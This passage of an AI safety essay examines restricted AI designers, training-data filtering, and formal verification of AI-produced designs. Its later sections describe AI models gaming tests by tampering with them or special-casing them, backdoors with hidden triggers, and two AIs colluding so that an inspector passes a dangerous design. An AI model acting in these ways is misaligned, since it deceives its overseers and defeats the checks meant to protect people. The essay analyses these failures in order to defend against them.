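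This case is fairly encouraging for the division of labour. The workers at Oak Ridge lacked the physics they needed to space the boxes safely, but they did not need to know strategy, such as which city the bomb was for. Planners can give a restricted AI as much physics as it needs. The case also shows why they should explain any physical reason for a rule, since a rule about boxes in a room, given without its reason, might not have covered boxes behind a wall.

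The other story is less encouraging. At Los Alamos, a group of young army engineers ran punched-card machines that calculated how much energy a bomb would release. Nobody had told them what the numbers were. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group and got permission to tell them what they were working on. He says they then finished nine problems in three months, nine times their earlier rate. They began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. When they found a mistake in a deck of about fifty cards, for example, they recalculated only the ten or so cards it had affected while the main deck kept running.

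Several things changed at once, though. The previous head of the group had become absorbed in clever uses of the machines and stopped supervising anybody. The group had also started running several problems through the machines at the same time. Much of the improvement may have been morale, which an AI may not need. The part that would carry over to an AI is the engineers' new understanding of what a result meant, for example that a higher pressure meant more energy released. Planners could tell an AI that much without mentioning a war. But the more an AI knows about which results matter, the better it can choose between designs, and the more it learns about what the device is for.

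The same account includes an example of how a secret purpose can be revealed by accident. The physicists leaving Princeton for Los Alamos had orders not to buy their train tickets at the town's small station, because a rush of passengers for Albuquerque would look suspicious. Feynman assumed that everyone else would obey, so he bought his there. The planners had not considered the freight, and the clerk was pleased to finally have an explanation for the crates of equipment that the laboratory had been sending to Albuquerque for weeks.

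### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A restricted AI would have to start out ignorant of people. Research on language models gives some idea of whether developers can arrange that by filtering the text a model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

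The filtered models did no better than random guessing on the stricter of two tests of the missing knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated skills. They also tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it.

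Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent was only about a thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew. On medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance.

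Rathi and Radford found that the filter had little effect on nearby skills, with a slight loss in biology and none in other sciences. This is encouraging for a plan that needs an AI to know electronics but not AI design, although nobody has shown that those two subjects separate as cleanly. The tests were multiple-choice, and the models were fairly weak. A slight loss on such a test might be a serious loss for an AI that has to invent something. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

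It is less clear how much a model can work out about a subject that its makers removed from its training data. An older model, GPT-2, learned from English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and users could still get basic French out of it. It had learned the French from those few words rather than deducing it from English. Rathi and Radford compared hiding medical words from models completely with letting models read the words without training them to predict them. The models that never saw the words needed about four times as much medical text as the others to catch up with an unfiltered model, so even just reading the words had taught the other models something.

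The filtered models could also recognise medical language, even though medicine had been filtered out of their training data. A simple classifier reading their internal states could separate medical from non-medical words nearly as well as it could with an unfiltered model, but it struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They also trained the largest model to decline medical questions, and it did so about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training. Builders could use this ability to make a design AI stop and report when a specification strays into a forbidden subject. A more capable AI might also use it to notice that somebody had kept a subject from it.

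The most important result for a plan built on specifications is that filtered models can use knowledge the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each abstract with its question. An AI with no knowledge of opponents could likewise use whatever a threat model contained about them. A further treatment, which scrambles a model's processing of a chosen topic, stopped it from using supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text used together. O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in a model's ability to use supplied text, because its owner could give sensitive knowledge only to trusted users. Planners could similarly give the AI a fact about the world only for the task that needs it.

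Letting the AI search for information would undo the limits on what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model trained without a capability may still acquire it through tools that retrieve documents. The AI could not be allowed to browse the internet, and people would have to remove forbidden material from every paper and test report before showing it to the AI.

Knowledge of biological weapons and medicine is also easier to remove from training data than knowledge of people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but has worked less well for tendencies such as writing toxic text. Knowledge of how people behave is spread through novels, news, manuals and scientific papers, so a filter that removed every document in which people want something would leave very little.

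### Building a restricted designer on purpose

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, published in September 2025, proposes rewriting the documents instead of filtering them. It describes what MIRI would try if it were forced to run a single international AI project, with all other AI development banned. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate their facts into a special-purpose language. The project would then train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it did not learn about a larger world, human psychology or ways to reprogram itself. MIRI would not train it on the papers themselves, because they mention the wider world and reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. The project would stop at the first warning sign, but MIRI thinks such an AI might find cures for cancer and many disorders of ageing before then.

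MIRI says that an AI that kept getting better at medicine would eventually start to infer the world beyond it, because the facts of medicine are "shadows cast by a larger world". It lists subjects that it says would make an AI dangerous sooner, including computer science, AI research, human psychology and the game theory of conflict. MIRI would prefer that nobody try the project, and says it would trust at most ten or so people to run it.

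A decisive technology would be a harder case than medicine. Planners can specify a cancer drug by which cells it must kill and which it must spare, but a specification for chip-disabling machines would involve computers and opponents, which are close to two of the subjects on MIRI's list. The AI would start nearer to the point where MIRI would stop, so it would make fewer discoveries before reaching it. Planners who took MIRI's limit seriously would probably have to choose a device whose design involves neither subject, even if another device would be more certain to end the danger.

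The planners would also have to build the AI specially, restricting it from the first day of its training. Today's strongest systems are general models, and as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, their breadth is what makes them useful. Developers cannot easily turn one into a restricted designer after training. When Rathi and Radford trained a model to forget medicine it had already learned, the model needed a thirteenth as much medical text to regain the knowledge as a model that had never seen the medical words needed to learn it.

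That work still has far to go. O'Brien and colleagues say that the largest filtered models in these experiments could not compete even with other open models of similar size, and a restricted designer would have to be better at its subject than any human expert. A team that started training such a designer would also own, or could rent, a general model that could begin the design immediately. Every month of delay would make it more tempting to use that model instead.

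## Checking that the design meets the specification and does nothing more

Even an AI that learned nothing about people could return a faulty design, or a design for a machine that does more than anybody asked. The fourth premise therefore requires people to check the design, before they build and release the device, to establish that the device meets the specification and has no other important effects. The second task is harder because a specification contains a limited number of requirements, while a machine can do any number of other things.

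### Whether anyone can check a pivotal output

Yudkowsky argues in three steps that no AI output can be both strong enough to end the danger and simple enough for people to check.

1. If people already knew everything a pivotal output relies on, they could carry out the act today. They can't, so the output must rely on facts that the AI has worked out and people have not.
2. The output takes effect in the real world, which people only partly understand. Without the AI's facts, they can't trace all its consequences.
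3. People who can't trace the consequences can't tell whether the output is safe to use.

He concludes that a checkable pivotal output would be another form of weak pivotal act, and that none exists. He adds that nobody could promise to foresee every effect of a plan made by an equally clever person who was trying to fool them. An AI whose plans people could fully foresee would therefore have to be much weaker than humans in that field.

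The first step concerns what people know before the AI starts work. They might learn the missing facts from the design or an accompanying explanation, since an answer is often much easier to check than to find. Few people can open a good safe without its combination, but anyone given the combination can check it by turning the dial. People may also lack the labour, if the design takes more calculation than they could do in a century.

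Yudkowsky says that someone in the thirteenth century who saw the correct design of an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits laws of physics that nobody then knew. That seems right, but that person could switch the machine on and feel the cold air. People can therefore test whether a device does what they want without understanding how it works. But a medieval tester would not have discovered that some refrigerants damage the ozone layer when they leak. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if people cannot find the harmful consequences by either reasoning or testing. This is much more plausible for effects that nobody has listed than for the specified effect.

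The third step is stricter than safety requires. People need to know only that no consequence is unacceptable, and engineers often establish this by proving a limit. For example, they can show that a casing never gets hotter than 60 degrees without predicting its exact temperature.

The division of labour also changes what people have to check. In Yudkowsky's argument, the AI returns a sequence of actions and people must work out the results, whereas here it returns a design and people choose the actions. A zoo can predict how a turnstile will affect its takings without reading the controller's code, if the controller keeps to its specification. Planners could likewise use S and W to predict the consequences of using a device, if they knew that it did what S requires and nothing more. Whether they could know this is easiest to examine in mathematics.

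### A pivotal act that consists of a proof

In mathematics, people can check results that they don't understand. A proof assistant such as Lean is software for writing theorems and proofs in a formal language, where each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step, accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones regardless of who wrote them or why.

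In one of the conversations MIRI released in 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Ngo thought an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky said that if an AI could carry out a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, this would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He added that he would not know how to build such an AI safely.

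He did suggest how an AI might prove a single theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It might learn a vast number of fairly shallow patterns through self-play, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But to make the proof pivotal, he had to imagine aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for it. He denied that producing such a proof had much in common with helping people solve alignment.

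A proof changes nothing until somebody acts on it, and then its value depends on facts outside mathematics. A proof checker can settle whether D, a mathematical description of a design, entails the specification S. If the planners also write their requirements R and their assumptions about the world W in a formal language, it can settle whether W and S together entail R. It can't settle whether W is true. Engineers could prove that the turnstile's controller always locks the barrier within 760 milliseconds, and the checker would accept the same proof even if the damper leaked.

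A proof checker also can't tell whether S contains everything it should. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the kernel would accept a proof that it does. A person would have to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

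### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to extend such checks to more of the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

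The world model corresponds to W in the Zave–Jackson formula. The safety specification can concern outcomes in the world, so it is closer to R than to S. Planners could apply the method to a restricted AI by accepting only designs that come with a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, so people need to understand that code but not the system or the proof. If the world model is right, this answers the first two steps of Yudkowsky's argument, because people can rely on facts they never learned.

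Much therefore depends on where the world model comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would give. They place a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited higher up, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics above those. For a new kind of molecular machine, the AI might be the only party able to write an accurate model, and then experts would have to audit the model as carefully as they would have audited the design. Physics alone would not be enough, because whether a molecule poisons people also depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to measure.

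People's behaviour is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without saying which is likely, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Like designing against every attack in a class, this would suit a restricted AI because nobody has to predict what anyone will do. But a set wide enough to cover whatever a nuclear-armed government might do includes launching its missiles. No design could satisfy "no war" for every behaviour in that set, so the planners would have to narrow it, which means predicting what the government will do.

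Errors in the model also accumulate over time. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each step is a week and ε is one in a thousand. A decisive device might have to work for fifty years, or about 2,600 weeks, and the guaranteed probability falls to about 7 per cent over that time. To keep it at 95 per cent, ε would have to be about one in 50,000.

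### The British programme and its critics

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million and aims to let large numbers of AI agents model and verify critical systems. David Dalrymple, its first director, is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, now directs it.

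The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a plan to fund a team to train specialised AI for the job because general models had exceeded his expectations for four or five releases in a row, and he now expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. Its original plan had assumed that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, which had proved false.

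Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on open-source tools and on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. Its call for proposals also offered £2 million to £3 million for a separate team to attack the verified software with AI tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026).

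Verified software has a good record under attack. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified components held up under sustained attempts to break them, including on a manned helicopter. The proofs took a great deal of skilled work, and ARIA hopes AI will do most of it. Ammann expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the search for proofs, and people will still have to audit these. For a decisive technology, that audit would fall to the planners.

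Critics doubt that the method will extend to physical devices. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong proof. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose guarantee covered only whether the onboard software would run as its programmers intended, not the landing on Mars or a short circuit in the computer. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that some of the proposals involving biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favours verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

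*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be imprecise and still be true. A model that gives the temperature only as "below 50 degrees" is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the device's surroundings with the model, and a simpler backup system that takes over when the two differ. A commenter on the reply called the claim that such models are feasible "risible", and argued that a monitor would be pointless if anybody believed the guarantee. The second point seems too strong, because a proof that depends on a model is more useful if something can detect when the model stops applying.

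How many harms a loose but true model can rule out depends on the device. Such a model of a sealed machine in a laboratory could still rule out most harms, but a model of the whole planet, loose enough to be certainly true, would probably rule out very few.

### Easy checking in 2026

AI has become much better at tasks where success is easy to test. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI can finish half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. For tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the estimate for March 2026 was between a month and several years, about twenty times longer than on the mixed tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. The author had expected a factor of about four.

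On a software project, the AI can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until it passes. A bad decision does little lasting harm because a failed test exposes it and the AI tries again. On two projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years, the author's agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of work, though the code was of low quality. On a research task that needed good ideas, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They often made poor choices there, or thought a result was good when it wasn't.

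An AI that does well on clear tests but shows weak judgement elsewhere would suit a division of labour in which people supply the judgement. But the estimate is for success half the time, and the author thinks the tasks would have to be much shorter for 90 per cent reliability. The AI's advantage also depends on quick tests. An agent can run a program thousands of times in a day, but a laboratory may need weeks to make and test one version of a molecular machine.

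Reliable checking takes the least effort in mathematics. A mathematician can accept an AI's Lean proof without trusting the AI, after checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If the AI writes its argument in ordinary language, somebody has to read it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI on mathematics and computer science alone, with a theorem prover as its only contact with the world. It could then do much of the verification while knowing little about anything else. But it would still learn computer science, which is on MIRI's list of subjects that would make an AI dangerous sooner.

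### Passing a test without doing the task

An AI that works to pass a test may find a way to pass without doing the task. Language models that write software sometimes tamper with the tests, or write a program that handles only the cases the tests cover. The Redwood Research post describes a milder problem, in which agents often skipped parts of a task or stopped before finishing it. Its author suspects that poor incentives in training caused some of what looked like stupidity in research projects.

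These are general models, and a restricted designer would know much less about people. But its developers would probably train it by rewarding it for passing tests, so it could learn the same habits. Because people write the tests, an AI that looks for ways around the tests may learn what its developers check, overlook and worry about. Cheating could therefore undermine the third premise as well as the fourth.

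Planners could keep some tests secret, but a secret test becomes less useful each time the AI learns the result. Suppose a bad design has a 1 per cent chance of passing the secret tests by luck. If the AI submits 100 such designs and the planners accept any that passes, there is a 63 per cent chance that they accept a bad one. The planners would need new tests for each round, or a rule that a few failures end the project.

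In an interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple says that a proof kernel is "much harder" to cheat than a set of test cases, because the AI has to prove its program correct in every case. That is a strong reason to use proofs wherever a device's specification allows them. The AI could still exploit a gap in the specification or in the model of the hardware. A program that has been proved correct can fail if the chip it runs on misbehaves, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

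### Physical tests and hidden functions

Tests of the finished device are good at showing that it does what the specification demands under the conditions they cover, but they are poor at finding a hidden function that operates only when a particular trigger occurs. Suppose a chip behaves perfectly unless it receives one particular sequence of 128 binary digits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such sequences, so testers who tried a billion every second for a year would have about one chance in 10²² of finding the trigger.

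Passing many tests would not help much, because someone who plants a hidden function chooses a trigger that the tests are unlikely to include. The same problem affects the AI that produces the design. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a model could contain a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

Inspectors could read the design and reject any part without a stated purpose. But they could miss a small hidden circuit, since one that recognises a 128-digit code might need only a few thousand transistors and a large AI chip has tens of billions. A part with a stated purpose can also do a second job. Some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit affected its output despite having no visible connection to it. To reduce this problem, planners could make the AI build only from a catalogue of parts that people understand, joined in standard ways, and accept a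 larger or slower device.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which engineers prove the properties of simple sensors, memories and processors and then combine them into larger systems, with a proof at every level. They suggest starting with machines that need only a short specification, such as AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Treaty hardware is similar. Its guarantee processor has to count operations and check signatures, and engineers could probably prove that a small program does both, but they would still have to test the enclosure physically.

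Planners might also have a second AI inspect the design. Yudkowsky fears that the two AIs would cooperate, even if they wanted different things. In his example, the designer hides an offer in the design that only a superhuman inspector would notice, and the inspector passes a dangerous design in return for a share of what the designer gains. Such a deal requires both AIs to have strategic aims of their own, which the restriction is meant to prevent. A proof kernel avoids the problem because it is only a few hundred lines of code and has no aims.

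Checking the design does not show that the factory followed it, so inspectors can also dismantle a random sample of the finished devices and compare them with the design. A fairly small sample would probably reveal an extra component that the factory had added to many of the devices. If a hidden function is part of the design itself, every copy contains it, and dismantling copies helps only if inspectors can recognise what the relevant part does. For molecular machines, they would have to determine how the atoms are arranged and then work out everything that arrangement can do.

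A designer that wants a hidden function to survive testing has to find some difference between the tests and real use. This is harder for an AI that knows nothing about its testers, but physical differences may be enough, such as the number of copies nearby or the time since manufacture. The specification itself may create such a difference. If chip-disabling machines must stay undetectable for 60 days and then act within an hour, testers can't take 60 days without activity as evidence that nothing is wrong. They would have to run every trial past the sixtieth day, and a machine that its targets can't detect is also harder for its owners to monitor.

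Treaty hardware is easier to check than chip-disabling machines because nobody has to hide it. Each government can examine the enclosures before they are sealed and dismantle its own random sample, and each has a strong reason to look for functions that a rival may have hidden there. The owners of chip-disabling machines would have to do all their checking in secret, using only experts they could trust to keep the secret.
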